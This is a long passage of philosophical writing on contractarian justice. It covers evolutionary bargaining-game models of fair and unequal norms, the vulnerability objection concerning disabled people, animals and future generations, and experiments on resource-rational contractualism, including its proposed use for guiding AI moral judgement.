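The game has three equilibria in which each player makes a definite demand: both demand 5, or one demands 6 and the other 4. None wastes anything. A player who demands 4 always gets it, while a player who demands 6 gets it only if the other demands 4.

### Why equal division is common in a single population

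The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied this game using the replicator dynamic, a rule borrowed from biology. A demand becomes more common when it earns more than the average, as it would if people copied those who were doing well. The population ends up either with everyone demanding 5 or with two-thirds demanding 4 and one-third demanding 6. In the mixed population, someone who demands 6 succeeds two times in three and averages 4, the same as someone who demands 4, while a newcomer who demands 5 averages only 3.33. So the mixture lasts, even though everyone would do better if they all demanded 5.

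Equal division is nevertheless the most common outcome in many such models. The philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor, in *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?*, explains that 5 is the only demand that divides the resource exactly when both people make it. Two people who demand 6 get nothing, and two who demand 4 leave 2 of the 10 units unclaimed.

People can reach the same result by learning from their own experience instead of copying others. Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, simulated people who could demand 30, 50 or 70 per cent of a pie. Each remembered their last few opponents' demands and usually chose whatever would have done best against them, but occasionally chose at random. In one run with 100 people, nearly everyone was demanding half after 80 periods. In another, the population fell into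 a "fractious" state, in which people switched between 30 and 70 and never learned to compromise. They averaged about a quarter of the pie, half of what equal division would have given them.

If memories are long, the population is large enough and random choices are rare, people will eventually spend most of their time at or near equal division. But even with only ten people, a memory of 13 encounters and a 10 per cent chance of choosing at random, it took more than 100,000 periods on average to get from the fractious state to equal division.

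### What visible groups change

Suppose everyone is either a Blue or a Green, and people remember separately what members of each group have demanded. The labels mean nothing at first, but they allow people to coordinate on an unequal division. If every Blue demands 6 from Greens and every Green demands 4 from Blues, they never clash or waste anything, so equal division loses its special advantage.

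Chance alone can start this. Suppose 60 per cent of Blues and 30 per cent of Greens happen to demand 6 from the other group, and the rest demand 4. Demanding 6 then earns a Blue 4.2 on average and a Green 2.4, while demanding 4 earns either of them 4. So more Blues start demanding 6 and more Greens settle for 4, and each change makes the other more attractive. Axtell and colleagues found that equal division is still more stable in the very long run, but unequal norms can last for an immense number of periods.

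In *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, the philosopher Justin Bruner used the replicator dynamic to simulate two groups of the same size, starting from random mixtures of demands. Nearly 60 per cent of the simulations ended in equal division between the groups. Each group came out ahead in about half of the rest.

### How power affects the norm

O'Connor and Bruner modelled three ways one group can have more power than another. Its members may have a higher disagreement payoff, as a husband does if he would be better off than his wife after a divorce. They may have more income from elsewhere, so that any one bargain matters less to them. Or they may have a better outside option, which lets them avoid bargaining altogether. In each case, the more powerful group was more likely to get favourable terms, or less likely to get poor ones.

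*Power by Association* (LaCroix and O'Connor 2022) gives an example of how this happens. Suppose Rose remembers Bill demanding 5 once and 6 three times, while he remembers her demanding 4 every time. Over those four rounds, demanding 4 would have earned Rose a total of 16, demanding 5 would have earned her 5, and demanding 6 would have earned her nothing. So she demands 4 again, Bill demands 6 again, and they never change. But if Rose gets 4 whenever they fail to agree, the totals are 16, 17 and 16. She now tries demanding 5, and with some luck they can end up with Rose always getting 6 and Bill always getting 4.

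More generally, someone who expects a demand of either 5 or 6 does better by demanding 5 than 4 if the chance of a 6 is below 1/(5 − *D*), where *D* is their disagreement payoff. This threshold is one in five for a payoff of 0 and one in two for a payoff of 3. Powerful people don't have to threaten anyone in this model. They lose less when bargaining fails, so they can hold out for more, and the others learn to give way.

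The other group may then give way to people who don't have that power. LaCroix and O'Connor simulated two groups of five people with a memory of ten encounters, running each version a thousand times. Nine of the ten people had a disagreement payoff of 0. As they raised the tenth person's payoff from 0 to 4.5, that person's whole group became more likely to get 6 and less likely to get 4. People in the other group learned from dealing with the powerful member and treated everyone else in that group the same way. Harman's compromise depended on what the rich and the poor had to lose, but in this model a few rich people can improve the terms for members of their group who are no richer than the people they bargain with.

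The effect depends on people meeting at random before they settle into permanent pairs. When the researchers paired people off permanently at the start, only the powerful gained. When people first met at random for 100 rounds, and the powerful had a disagreement payoff of 4.5, 90 per cent of the powerful ended up demanding 6, as did 31 per cent of the others in their group. That 31 per cent is about twice the share that would have demanded 6 without any difference in power. A group also gained if its powerful members were seen twice as often as the other group's, even when both groups had the same number of them.

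This might help explain why women who earn as much as their husbands, or more, still tend to do more of the housework. If each couple bargained separately, we would expect them to divide it about equally. But a norm that formed when most wives had little money could still govern how couples divide housework when the wife has plenty. The model doesn't show that this happened, and older beliefs about women's work could have had the same result. Once a norm favours one group, its members can also build up wealth, which raises their disagreement payoff in later bargains.

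Power may matter less to real people than to simulated ones. In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), subjects earned their disagreement payoffs before bargaining. They made less use of a strong position than theory predicts, as did people in earlier bargaining experiments.

### Why a minority can lose

A group can also do badly just because it is small. Suppose nine people in ten are Blue, the rest are Green, and people meet at random. Nine in ten of a Green's encounters are then with Blues, but only one in ten of a Blue's is with a Green. Greens therefore learn to deal with Blues about nine times as fast as Blues learn to deal with Greens.

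Learning quickly sounds like an advantage, but it means that the Greens adapt to whatever the Blues happen to be doing at first. If the Blues' early demands are random, the safe demand of 4 is the Greens' best choice. By the time the Blues have learned much about Greens, they find that Greens demand 4, so they demand 6. O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, compares this to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver can still react, and so is the one who swerves. (Biologists use the name "Red King" for cases in which the slower-evolving species gains. The better-known Red Queen effect favours the faster one.)

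The result depends on how unequal the possible demands are. The table shows what a fast learner would earn on average against someone equally likely to make each of the three demands, and which group O'Connor found more likely to come out ahead.

| Possible demands | Average from low demand | Average from 5 | Average from high demand | Group favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 3.33 | 2 | Majority |
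| 3, 5, 7 | 3 | 3.33 | 2.33 | Majority |
| 2, 5, 8 | 2 | 3.33 | 2.67 | Minority |
| 1, 5, 9 | 1 | 3.33 | 3 | Minority |

The majority gains when the low demand does better than the high one against random opponents, and the minority gains when the high demand does better. But the minority's advantage is small, because demanding 5 is the best choice in those cases and most simulations end in equal division.

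Bruner simulated bargaining in which the possible demands were 4, 5 and 6. When the minority made up 1 per cent of the population, it ended up with 4 in about 62 per cent of simulations and with 6 in fewer than 7 per cent. This disadvantage disappeared under a different learning rule, in which the same fraction of each group switched to its best reply in every period, so both groups adapted equally fast.

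O'Connor replaced imitation with individual memory and found the effect again. In 10,000 runs for each setting, with 20 people, a memory of ten and possible demands of 4.5, 5 and 5.5, a large enough majority was nearly certain to get 5.5. A little initial hostility made things worse for the minority. With demands of 3, 5 and 7 and a majority of 90 per cent, the majority's chance of getting 7 rose from 20 per cent to about 85 per cent as people became more likely to open with the highest demand when they first met the other group. Risk aversion also hurts minorities, because it makes the safe demand more attractive. People with few assets tend to be more risk-averse.

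In an experiment, 112 people bargained for real money in groups that differed only in size, and the results supported the effect. But size can't explain every unequal norm. Black South Africans were a large majority under apartheid, and women are about half of most populations. O'Connor suggests the effect is more likely in workplaces, because the first women in law and the first Black academics in white departments were heavily outnumbered. They also faced existing norms against them, and when she added such norms to the model, the majority's advantage grew.

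### Choosing whom to deal with

In most of these simulations, people have to bargain with whomever they meet. Debove, Baumard and André (2015), in *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners*, modelled a population of strong and weak individuals who divided the benefits of cooperation in something like an ultimatum game. They found that the strong ended up sharing equally with the weak, even when they changed the size of the population or the proportion of weak individuals. They attribute this result to partner choice, the ability to look for someone else to cooperate with.

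A simple example shows why this can work. Suppose any two people produce 10 by working together, and Rose is strong enough to insist on 6 from anyone who stays with her. Bill is weak, but he can leave and work with another weak person. They would get 5 each, since neither can bully the other. If Bill loses 0.2 in finding that person, he will refuse anything below 4.8 from Rose. She can't use her strength on people who leave, and she needs a partner as much as they do.

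The example assumes that the weak are as productive as the strong. Suppose instead that two strong people produce 10 together, two weak people produce 6, and a mixed pair produces 8. A strong person can get 5 by working with another strong person, and a weak person can get 3 by working with another weak person, so a mixed pair will give 5 to the strong partner and 3 to the weak one. Debove, Baumard and André (2017), in *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, use partner choice to study this kind of fairness, in which rewards depend on contribution.

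Partners also have to be available. If two deckhands want the only job on the only boat, each will offer to work for less than the other. In *Partner choice creates fairness in humans* (2015), Debove, André and Baumard note that people in experiments become either over-generous or over-selfish when they compete to be chosen. They argue that outside options can explain how partner choice could still lead to fair division. For example, if each deckhand can earn 4 on shore, neither will take the job for less.

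O'Connor and Bruner's results are compatible with this. They found that giving one group a better outside option helped that group. Partner choice protects the weak when their alternatives are about as good as everyone else's. If every Blue demands 6, a Green gains nothing by leaving one Blue for another. To do better, he has to be able to work with other Greens or find a Blue who will accept less. Bruner let people meet members of their own group more often than they would by chance. The norm that disadvantaged the minority was just as likely to develop, but it applied to fewer of the minority's interactions.

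### Can a stable norm be unacceptable?

All three norms in the demand game are stable, efficient and mutually advantageous, so none of these properties gives us a reason to prefer equal division.

Skyrms used the equal outcome to explain how a concept of justice might have evolved, but the agents in his model don't believe that equal shares are right. They demand 5 because it earns them more, and Greens demand 4 under an unequal norm for the same reason. An error theorist can accept both explanations without concluding that either norm is just, though the Greens still have good reason to want a different norm.

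Knowing where a norm came from helps people who want to change it. A division of 6 and 4 could result from prejudice, power, group size or accident, and we can't tell which from the division alone. Bruner points out that if group size is responsible, reducing prejudice may not be enough to help the minority.

A single Green can't change the norm, because a Green who demands 5 gets nothing while Blues go on demanding 6. But if more than one in six Greens demand 5, a Blue who demands 6 averages less than 5 and would do better to demand 5. If Blues have a disagreement payoff of 4, more than half of the Greens have to demand 5, so the power that can help establish an unequal norm also makes it harder to overturn. Until the Blues give way, a Green who demands 5 loses the 4 she could have had in each encounter with a Blue who demands 6, so each Green is tempted to leave the higher demand to others,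 like the players in Koons's games.

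## Disabled people, animals and future people in a contract for mutual advantage

A Green who settles for 4 still has something that Blues want, but some people have nothing that others want. If the only reason to accept a moral rule is that everyone who keeps it gains, nobody has a reason to keep rules for these people's sake. Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, calls this the Vulnerability Objection. Its proponents argue that justice as mutual advantage would deny protection to those who need it most.

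### Hume's powerless creatures

In his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined a rational species living among us, but so weak in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment. He thought we would be "bound by the laws of humanity to give gentle usage to these creatures", but that justice wouldn't restrain us and they could have no rights or property.

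Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection*, points out that Hume was uneasy about the real case of Europeans in the Americas, who had been "tempted to imagine" that they stood in this relation to the native peoples, and had often abandoned justice and even humanity. Hume evidently thought this was wrong, but didn't explain why their conduct was unjust as well as cruel. He could have said that the native peoples were able to fight back, but then the injustice would depend on how well they could fight.

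Gauthier accepted the same consequence for his own theory. He wrote that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality".

*Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson 2022) distinguishes two things people can offer each other: they can add to what there is to share, or they can refrain from doing harm. Someone who can do neither gives self-interested people no reason to include them. Contributing something is not enough either if the person needs more than they add. Suppose ten people produce 100 and share it equally. An eleventh person who adds 12 raises each share from 10 to about 10.2. If he adds only 4, the others could still gain a little by giving him slightly less than 4. But if he needs 6 to survive, keeping him alive leaves the others with 2 less in total.

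Hume's creatures might contribute a great deal, since they are rational and could presumably work. But they can't stop anyone from taking what they produce, and a contribution improves a person's terms only if that person can withhold it.

### How the three cases differ

Most disabled people can contribute, but the way other people have arranged things prevents many of them from doing so. *Justice through Trust* (Silvers and Francis 2005) describes a case in Tennessee in which officials jailed a wheelchair user because he failed to crawl back up the courthouse stairs after a recess. He needed a way into the courtroom, not a share of anyone's income.

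A self-interested majority will install a lift only if it gains by doing so. Suppose a woman would produce 30 if her workplace had a lift, and needs 6 to live on. If the lift costs 20, the others can gain up to 4 by paying for it and employing her. If it costs 30, they lose 6. Her abilities are the same in both cases, so whether the bargain includes her depends on the price of the lift. Some people with profound intellectual disabilities would add very little under any arrangement anyone has thought of.

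Many animals contribute. A hen may lay eggs worth far more than her feed, but she can't withhold them to get a larger cage, so her owner has reason to give her only what keeps her laying. Some philosophers describe the domestication of dogs and horses as an unspoken contract, and Mary Midgley argued that domestication depended on people and animals responding to one another's social signals. The idea of a contract fits a sheepdog better than a hen in a battery cage. It is also hard to say whether a farm animal has gained from the arrangement, because it would never have existed without farming.

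Other animals can hurt us, but this doesn't help them bargain either, because a threat is useful in bargaining only if the party making it can agree to stop. Rats spoil grain, for example, and people would happily leave them alone if they left the grain alone. But rats can't make that agreement, so people trap them.

Future people can't help or harm us, though we can greatly help or harm them. They will be able to bargain, but not with us. Our choices also affect which people will exist, so someone born into a polluted world may be unable to say that a cleaner policy would have left them better off, because under that policy their parents might never have met. DeGrazia (2012), in *Just(ice) in Time for Future Generations*, asks whether we can have obligations to people who don't exist yet, as well as to animals and to human beings who aren't persons.

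Gauthier tried to include later generations by pointing out that generations overlap. We cooperate with our children, they will cooperate with theirs, and so on, so nobody can treat any generation as the last one that matters. (By "the unborn" he may therefore have meant foetuses.) This works quite well for a pension system, in which each generation pays its parents and expects its children to pay, but less well for buried waste that will start to leak in two centuries. Our children might demand compensation for the waste if they expected their own children to demand some from them. But if each generation could pass only half of its expected loss back to the one before, then after six steps the people burying the waste would bear less than 2 per cent of the original loss.

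### Barry, Buchanan and Nussbaum

The political philosopher Brian Barry argued in *Theories of Justice* (1989) that mutual advantage fails as an account of justice because it turns differences in power into differences in what people may claim. He contrasted it with justice as impartiality, which requires terms that people could reasonably accept whatever their bargaining position. People usually appeal to justice when they can't get decent treatment by bargaining, so a theory that grants them only what they could bargain for is of little use to them. Barry also thought it absurd that we could do as we liked to later generations merely because they can't retaliate.

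Allen Buchanan's "Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice" (1990) criticizes the view that people have claims because they can contribute or because others need them to refrain from harm. On a subject-centred view, claims come from facts about the person, such as their needs or their capacity to suffer. Buchanan also objects that theories of reciprocity take the existing form of cooperation for granted, even though it helps determine who can contribute. Someone who can't read is a useful worker in a village of farmers but may be unemployable in an office. If justice applies only among contributors, choosing an economy that stops some people from contributing can't be unjust to them.

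Martha Nussbaum's *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) argues that contract theories fail to separate who chooses the rules from whom the rules are for. Because the parties to the contract are roughly equal adults seeking mutual advantage, the rules are made for people like them, and everyone else's interests are left until later. Nussbaum would start from a list of what a decent life requires, such as health, play and control over one's surroundings, and ask institutions to bring each person up to a minimum level. She extends the approach to animals, with different lists for different species.

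An error theorist can't accept any of these alternatives as a moral truth, because being able to suffer gives nobody a moral claim if being a possible bargainer doesn't. But Buchanan's argument about who can contribute and Nussbaum's about who chooses the rules don't depend on moral facts. They show that contractarians can't identify a fixed group of "those who can contribute" before any rules exist. A contractarian can answer that people will adapt a workplace when doing so is profitable, but that answer leaves out the woman whose adaptation costs 30.

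### Protection through people who care

A child with a severe disability may have nothing to bargain with, but her parents can refuse to support rules that leave her without help. This gives others a selfish reason to include her.

Christopher Morris developed this idea in "Moral Standing and Rational-Choice Contractarianism" (1991). In his sense, a being has moral standing if others owe duties *to* it, not just duties that concern it, as they may with a painting. Those who can restrain themselves and benefit from each other's restraint have primary standing. They can give secondary standing to others they care about. So the agreement can include a duty to the child herself, even though she isn't a party to the agreement and the duty exists because of what her parents want.

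Secondary standing can extend to pets and, through love of grandchildren, to people born in the next few decades. How far it extends depends on who cares and how much. Many people care about whales, but fewer care about carp. Eriksson points out that parents die, and that their children may not find anyone else who loves them. She also thinks it is dangerous for a person's food to depend on keeping somebody's affection, because the other person can mistreat them with little fear of loss.

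The burden also falls on people who care about those who need help. Suppose Rose and Bill split 10 equally, and Rose spends 4 of her share on what her disabled son needs. She has 1 left for herself, while Bill keeps 5. If Bill doesn't care about the boy, his survival counts in the bargain only as one of Rose's tastes, which she is free to spend her share on. If she asks Bill to help, he can demand something in return.

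### Insurance

Anyone may have an accident or a stroke, so self-interested people have reason to support a scheme that helps those who become disabled, just as they have reason to insure their houses. If one person in twenty will lose the ability to work, and a good pension for that person costs 10, each person can be insured for 0.5. Most people would think this worth paying for.

The scheme covers everyone who was healthy when it began and might not stay healthy. It doesn't cover someone disabled from birth, because insurance doesn't cover what has already happened. Prospective parents could take out insurance for a child who might be born disabled, which would bring in many people whom ordinary disability insurance leaves out. But this again depends on parental love, and people who don't expect any more children would have no selfish reason to stay in the scheme.

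Insurance gives us no reason to protect animals or future people, because none of us risks becoming an animal or needing help in the twenty-third century.

### Trust instead of bargaining

Silvers and Francis think contract theory went wrong by picturing a contract as a bargain. When a theory has excluded women or racial minorities because of false beliefs about their abilities, correcting those beliefs shows that they can bargain as well as anyone. No such correction can include people who really can't bargain. Silvers and Francis argue that the bargaining model reflects a nineteenth-century legal theory in which each side must receive something in exchange. In an older sense, people could make a contract for other good reasons.

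They propose thinking of the social contract as a project for building trust. Many people who can't negotiate can still trust others and be trusted. When a carer and a disabled person come to rely on each other, they may exchange nothing that counts as payment, but they strengthen a general climate of trust that benefits everyone. On this view, disabled people are active participants and not only recipients of care.

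A selfish version of this argument has some force. If people abandon those who can't retaliate, everyone has reason to worry about times when they can't retaliate themselves. For example, how a hospital treats patients who can't complain is good evidence of how it will treat the rest of us when we are unconscious.

Eriksson doubts that the benefit is large enough. Healthy people can also build trust, and disabled people vary in how trusting they are, like everyone else. Self-interested people would agree to provide care only if the extra trust was worth more to them than the resources the care required. They might also need fewer resources to reassure one another if they instead promised to look after anyone who has ever contributed. *Disability and Contractual Expectations*, a summary of a book on severe intellectual disability and the social contract, argues that attempts to include severely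 disabled people either fail to give them a robust moral status or make that status derivative or contingent.

The trust argument covers more than the insurance argument because it can include someone disabled from birth. It could even include a dog, though Silvers and Francis are writing about people. It doesn't cover anyone too impaired to trust, most wild animals, or people who won't be born until everyone now alive is dead.

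### Conventions that include the vulnerable

Vanderschraaf's answer, developed in *Strategic Justice*, is a game in which people meet in pairs over an indefinite number of rounds. In each round a person may be a provider, who produces a good, or a recipient. An active recipient can reject the provider's offer and destroy the good, so the provider has a reason to share it. An inactive recipient can do nothing, so the provider alone decides whether to share. Eriksson explains that the roles change at random, so a person who provides in one round may be helpless in a later one.

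Everyone does better under a rule of sharing equally with all recipients than under a rule of sharing only with active ones. Even someone who always meets inactive recipients when it is her turn to provide gains from sharing, if she is inactive herself more than 29.29 per cent of the time. The figure fits a scale on which the utility of a share is its square root. Half of a good is then worth about 0.71 of the whole, because the first half adds more utility than the second. She loses 0.29 by sharing when she provides, and gains 0.71 when she is inactive and someone shares with her. If she is inactive for a fraction *a* of the rounds and provides in the rest, she gains overall when 0.71*a* is more than 0.29(1 − *a*), that is, when *a* is above 0.29.

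Anyone who has given an innocent person less than half counts as guilty. To stop providers from cheating, others offer guilty people nothing and reject any offer from them. Under this rule, a selfish provider will share even with someone who is *always* inactive, because refusing would make the provider guilty.

Sugden restates the idea using a practice from working-class communities in Britain before the welfare state, in which workmates took up a collection for anyone who was ill. Suppose one of twenty workers, chosen at random, is ill each week. Each contribution costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the person who is ill. Two of the twenty can never contribute. On average, each worker's net gain over twenty weeks is:

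| Rule | Each of the 18 who can contribute | Each of the 2 who can't |
|---|---|---|
| No collections | 0 | 0 |
| Collections for everyone | 32 | 54 |
| Collections only for those who can contribute | 34 | 0 |

Suppose the group collects for everyone, and a worker who refuses to pay gets no help until he pays again. Refusing to pay for a disabled colleague saves him 1, but he has a one in twenty chance of falling ill the next week and losing 51, an average loss of about 2.5. So he pays, even if he cares only about himself.

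The last two rows show why Eriksson isn't satisfied. Each contributor would be better off by 2 if the group agreed to leave the disabled workers out. The threat of punishment explains why no single worker breaks the inclusive rule, but not why the eighteen would choose that rule, or keep it if they could change it together. The folk theorem implies that suitable punishments can sustain almost any rule. Eriksson adds that it is usually easy to tell who is permanently disabled, so the contributors could exclude those people without endangering their own cover.

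Vanderschraaf drops the requirement that people contribute in order to benefit, and asks only that they contribute if they can. Eriksson argues that this brings in a moral assumption that self-interest doesn't support, although Vanderschraaf criticizes Gauthier for doing much the same with property rights. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* helps to clarify what the model does and doesn't achieve. One example of a system of mutual advantage that protects the vulnerable is enough to answer the objection that such a system *can't* protect them, but no number of examples can answer the objection that it doesn't *guarantee* their protection.

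Sugden agrees with Eriksson that the relation between the eighteen and the two isn't mutually advantageous, since no self-interested pair would have made such an agreement. But he thinks the inclusive rule could easily arise once the healthy workers had a scheme of their own. It is a small mental step from "everyone who isn't ill should contribute" to "everyone who isn't ill should contribute if they can". Hume noticed that people apply general rules beyond the cases that gave rise to them. Turning away a colleague who couldn't pay would also feel inhumane.

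This reply seems the most believable, partly because it doesn't assume that everybody gains. It covers disabled people who live among contributors and resemble them enough that people extend the rule to them. It is less likely to cover animals, because few people think of them as fellow members of the group who happen to be unable to contribute. Future people could benefit from a convention of leaving things as one found them, if each generation punished its own members for breaking it. But a whole generation could drop the convention, and the people this harmed would not yet be alive to object.

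### Do people's moral judgements fit a bargain?

Most people think it is wrong to torture a cat or to poison a river that only their descendants will use. These judgements are a problem for the claim that moral thinking is a search for mutually beneficial agreements. In *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, a 2026 commentary on the theory of Levine and colleagues, Lloyd argues that they underestimate how many ordinary judgements their theory can't easily explain, such as those about animals and future generations. He also thinks they exaggerate how much rival theories leave unexplained. A theory on which people care about suffering, for example, can easily explain why they think it is wrong to torture a cat.

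Levine and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They accept that many people believe those with little or no bargaining power have basic rights, and say their theory in its present form doesn't cover this belief. They suggest that people may have learned general standards from dealing with one another and then applied them everywhere, which resembles Hume's remark about general rules. This might explain why people apply "don't be cruel" to cats, but not why they exempt the animals they eat, unless bargaining power or appetite limits how far they apply the standard.

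In another commentary, *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, Rompikuntla and Shivnekar argue that we can't explain people's judgements about unequal dealings without principles of fairness that go beyond strategic self-interest. If these critics are right, bargaining is at most part of the explanation of what people now believe. It might still supply good rules for people who have given up those beliefs, because a replacement for morality doesn't have to reproduce everything it replaces.

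### Can an error theorist call exclusion a defect?

Vanderschraaf says that a theory which denies the vulnerable all the advantages of justice is "no proper account of justice at all". An error theorist can agree if this is a claim about what people mean by "justice". Most speakers would not call a society just if it let disabled people starve, so a theory that implies it is just probably misdescribes the concept. This is a serious problem for anyone who says that justice *is* mutual advantage, but a smaller one for a reformer who offers mutual advantage as a new concept to replace the old one.

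An error theorist can't say that exclusion is wrong regardless of what anyone wants. Sugden, following Hume, asks what more we would need once people have a rule of helping those who can't contribute, feel obliged to follow it, and have reason to go on following it. Vanderschraaf wants to know whether it is a rule of *justice*, but Sugden isn't sure what that would mean or why it would matter. For Hume, duties of humanity come from different feelings than duties of justice do, but they needn't be weaker. A father's duty to look after his children, for example, is as strict as the duty to repay a debt.

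Gauthier set people's affections aside, but an error theorist doesn't have to. If most people care about a disabled stranger, rules that ignore the stranger give those people less of what they want, which they can reasonably call a defect. But the stranger's protection is then only as strong as that concern and the bargaining power of the people who feel it.

"Something many people dislike" is therefore accurate, but it understates the complaint. Contractarians usually judge a set of rules by whether the contributors would accept it. If there are no moral facts, nothing makes the contributors' point of view the correct one. A disabled person who would starve under the rules has as much reason to reject them as the contributors have to adopt them. She would not be mistaken to reject them, but she has no way to make the contributors take her objection into account.

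## Simulated bargaining as a guide to human and AI moral judgement

Someone can also be missing from a bargain just because they are on holiday. If water were pouring through the ceiling of the empty house next door, most people would break a window to get in and turn the water off. They know they shouldn't break other people's windows, but they are confident the owner would agree to it.

According to Levine and colleagues' theory of resource-rational contractualism, much of moral judgement is an attempt to work out what everyone affected would agree to if they could negotiate. Real negotiations take time, so people mostly rely on shortcuts that give roughly the same result. An error theorist can accept this as an explanation of why people judge as they do. Some of the same researchers now want AI systems to make decisions in a similar way, which means somebody has to specify the bargain.

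### From negotiation to rules

People can save effort by imagining a negotiation instead of holding one, or by reusing the result of an earlier one. They can also save effort by settling something more general than the case in front of them, such as a rule or how much weight each person's welfare should get. Combining these options gives nine methods, which Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, the AI version of the theory.

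| What people settle | By negotiating | By imagining a negotiation | By reusing an earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case | A citizens' assembly debates a policy | Virtual bargaining: predicting what those affected would agree to | Following a precedent |
| Weights for each person's welfare | A health body decides how to share scarce resources | Working out how little a choice would seem to value someone | Applying established weights |
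| A rule | A legislature passes a law | Universalization: asking what would happen if everyone did the same | Following the rule |

Weights can sometimes replace a bargain. In the earlier example, ten tokens were worth $1 each to one person and $2 each to the other. If a dollar for the first person counts twice as much as a dollar for the second, giving all ten tokens to the second no longer produces a larger total than the Nash solution's equal split. In general, the Nash solution maximizes the weighted total when each person's weight is inversely proportional to their gain. We have to know the bargain's outcome to calculate these weights, so they save effort only if the same weights work for many cases.

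Rules usually take even less effort, but they don't fit every case. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, give the example of an office where employees must submit a weekly report by five on Friday. An employee who has spent all Friday helping her supervisor with an emergency can assume that the supervisor would accept the report late, but not if the supervisor has been complaining that she gets too little done. On this theory, people can tell when to break a rule because they can consider the kind of agreement the rule was meant to approximate.

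### The stranger and the neighbour's house

Virtual bargaining began as an account of how people coordinate without talking. Suppose Rose and Bill must each choose left or right. If both choose left, Rose gets 10 and Bill gets 9. If both choose right, Rose gets 1 and Bill gets 11. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Both matching pairs are equilibria, but each player can see that Rose would never agree to both choosing right, so they both choose left.

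Levine and colleagues tested whether people use the same reasoning to judge rule-breaking by inventing a story in which a rich stranger offers a man called Hank money to damage his neighbour's property. They recruited 360 people online and divided them into six groups. In five groups the stranger offered a sum between $100 and $1 million, and in the sixth he threatened the life of Hank's son. Everyone judged ten kinds of damage, from painting the neighbour's mailbox blue to demolishing the house. Another 100 people said how much they would want to be paid to let someone do these things to their own property.

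People were more likely to find the damage acceptable when the stranger offered more, and less likely when owners would want more compensation. The size of the offer wouldn't matter to someone who thought damaging other people's property was always wrong, or who cared only about how bad the damage was. But 59.7 per cent of participants rejected every case they saw, which fits the first of these views. The pattern remained among the other 123.

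The researchers also asked how much Hank should pay his neighbour if he took the money. Many people said half. Others named roughly enough to make up for the damage, or the whole offer if it was too small to cover it. Concern for the neighbour would explain compensating him, but not giving him half of $1 million for a blue mailbox.

A second experiment tested whether people think Hank owes the money to the person whose agreement he needed. Hank picks Steve's name out of the phone book and can earn $1 million by painting Steve's house. He has also read about Carol, whose house somebody painted by accident. Of the 163 people who passed the comprehension checks, 42.3 per cent thought Hank should accept and pay only Steve, and 41.7 per cent thought he should refuse. Seventeen people thought he should pay both Steve and Carol, and nobody thought he should pay only Carol. Only 1.8 per cent thought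 he should give the money to charity, where it would probably do the most good.

So people who judge as if they had imagined a bargain are about as common as people who stick to the rule. But the first group may not have imagined a bargain. They could be following another rule, "pay for what you damage", which is enough to explain why Hank owes money to Steve but not to Carol. The even splits are better evidence for virtual bargaining, though people may just think it fair to share a windfall with someone who helped to produce it, even unknowingly.

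The neighbour can demand a large share of the money only if the deal can't go ahead without him. Suppose a blue house would cost him $10,000. If the disagreement point is that nobody paints anything, the Nash solution is for Hank to pay him $505,000, so that each gains $495,000. But the neighbour is away, and Hank could paint the house without him. If that is the disagreement point, Hank starts with $1 million, and any payment would leave him worse off. The imaginary bargain favours the neighbour because it starts from a rule that he controls his own house. Virtual bargaining may therefore explain exceptions to property rules, but the rules themselves need a different explanation.

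### Do people expect less for the weaker party?

If moral judgements approximate bargains, people should think it right for the person with less bargaining power to get worse terms. Le Pargneux and Cushman tested this in *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*, which reports five experiments with 3,025 people in the United States. In one story, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. One of them must climb down and get muddy while the other holds the rope. Frank has more to lose if they can't agree, so he has less bargaining power.

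In the second experiment, 366 people read seven such stories and rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate it was for one of the characters to refuse the unpleasant job.

| Story | Stronger party refuses | Weaker party refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A wedding ring and a cheap watch are down a well | 59.2 | 32.4 |
| Two colleagues share a cab, and one has a slower train as his alternative | 48.8 | 36.4 |
| One of two colleagues will get a $100,000 bonus if a deal closes | 68.8 | 20.6 |
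| All seven stories | 53.2 | 32.2 |

People also thought it more appropriate for the stronger party than for the weaker one to ask the other to do the job. A third experiment varied how much the weaker party had to lose, for example by setting the possible bonus at $1,000, $10,000 or $100,000. This made almost no difference to how people judged his refusal, although in a real negotiation someone with more at stake should have to concede more.

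The third result suggests a simpler explanation. People may think that whoever benefits most from a job should do it, without considering what would happen if the two sides failed to agree. By that rule, the colleague with the bonus should catch the client at the airport, however large the bonus is. Either way, training an AI to copy these judgements would train it to expect more from people in weak positions.

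People don't always approve of what rational bargainers would do, though. In June 2026, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on resource-rational contractualism. For one of them, *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, Malter and Metcalfe asked people about two scenarios. In one, more than 80 per cent considered the Nash outcome immoral, and in the other, "immoral" was the most common answer. The first outcome was efficient, so people weren't just objecting to waste. Two scenarios aren't enough to establish how often this happens, but they show that people can recognize a rational bargain and still condemn it. A theorist who thinks that moral judgement approximates such bargains needs to explain why people condemn some of them.

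One possible reason is that people also judge the positions from which the parties start. In *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, Mullen and Bauman (2026) argue that a complete theory of moral judgement must cover whether existing distributions of wealth and power are just, as well as what people would agree to given their alternatives. They also point out that people are bad at imagining negotiations. Real negotiators overestimate how fair their own position is and how much the other side will agree with it, and they often still misunderstand each other after talking. If Hank imagines a bargain with his neighbour, it will probably favour him.

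Mullen and Bauman add that people often accept a result they would otherwise reject if they think the procedure was fair, for instance because they had a chance to speak. An imaginary negotiation doesn't give the absent person that chance. Even if Hank correctly predicts what his neighbour would have accepted, the neighbour may resent not having had a say.

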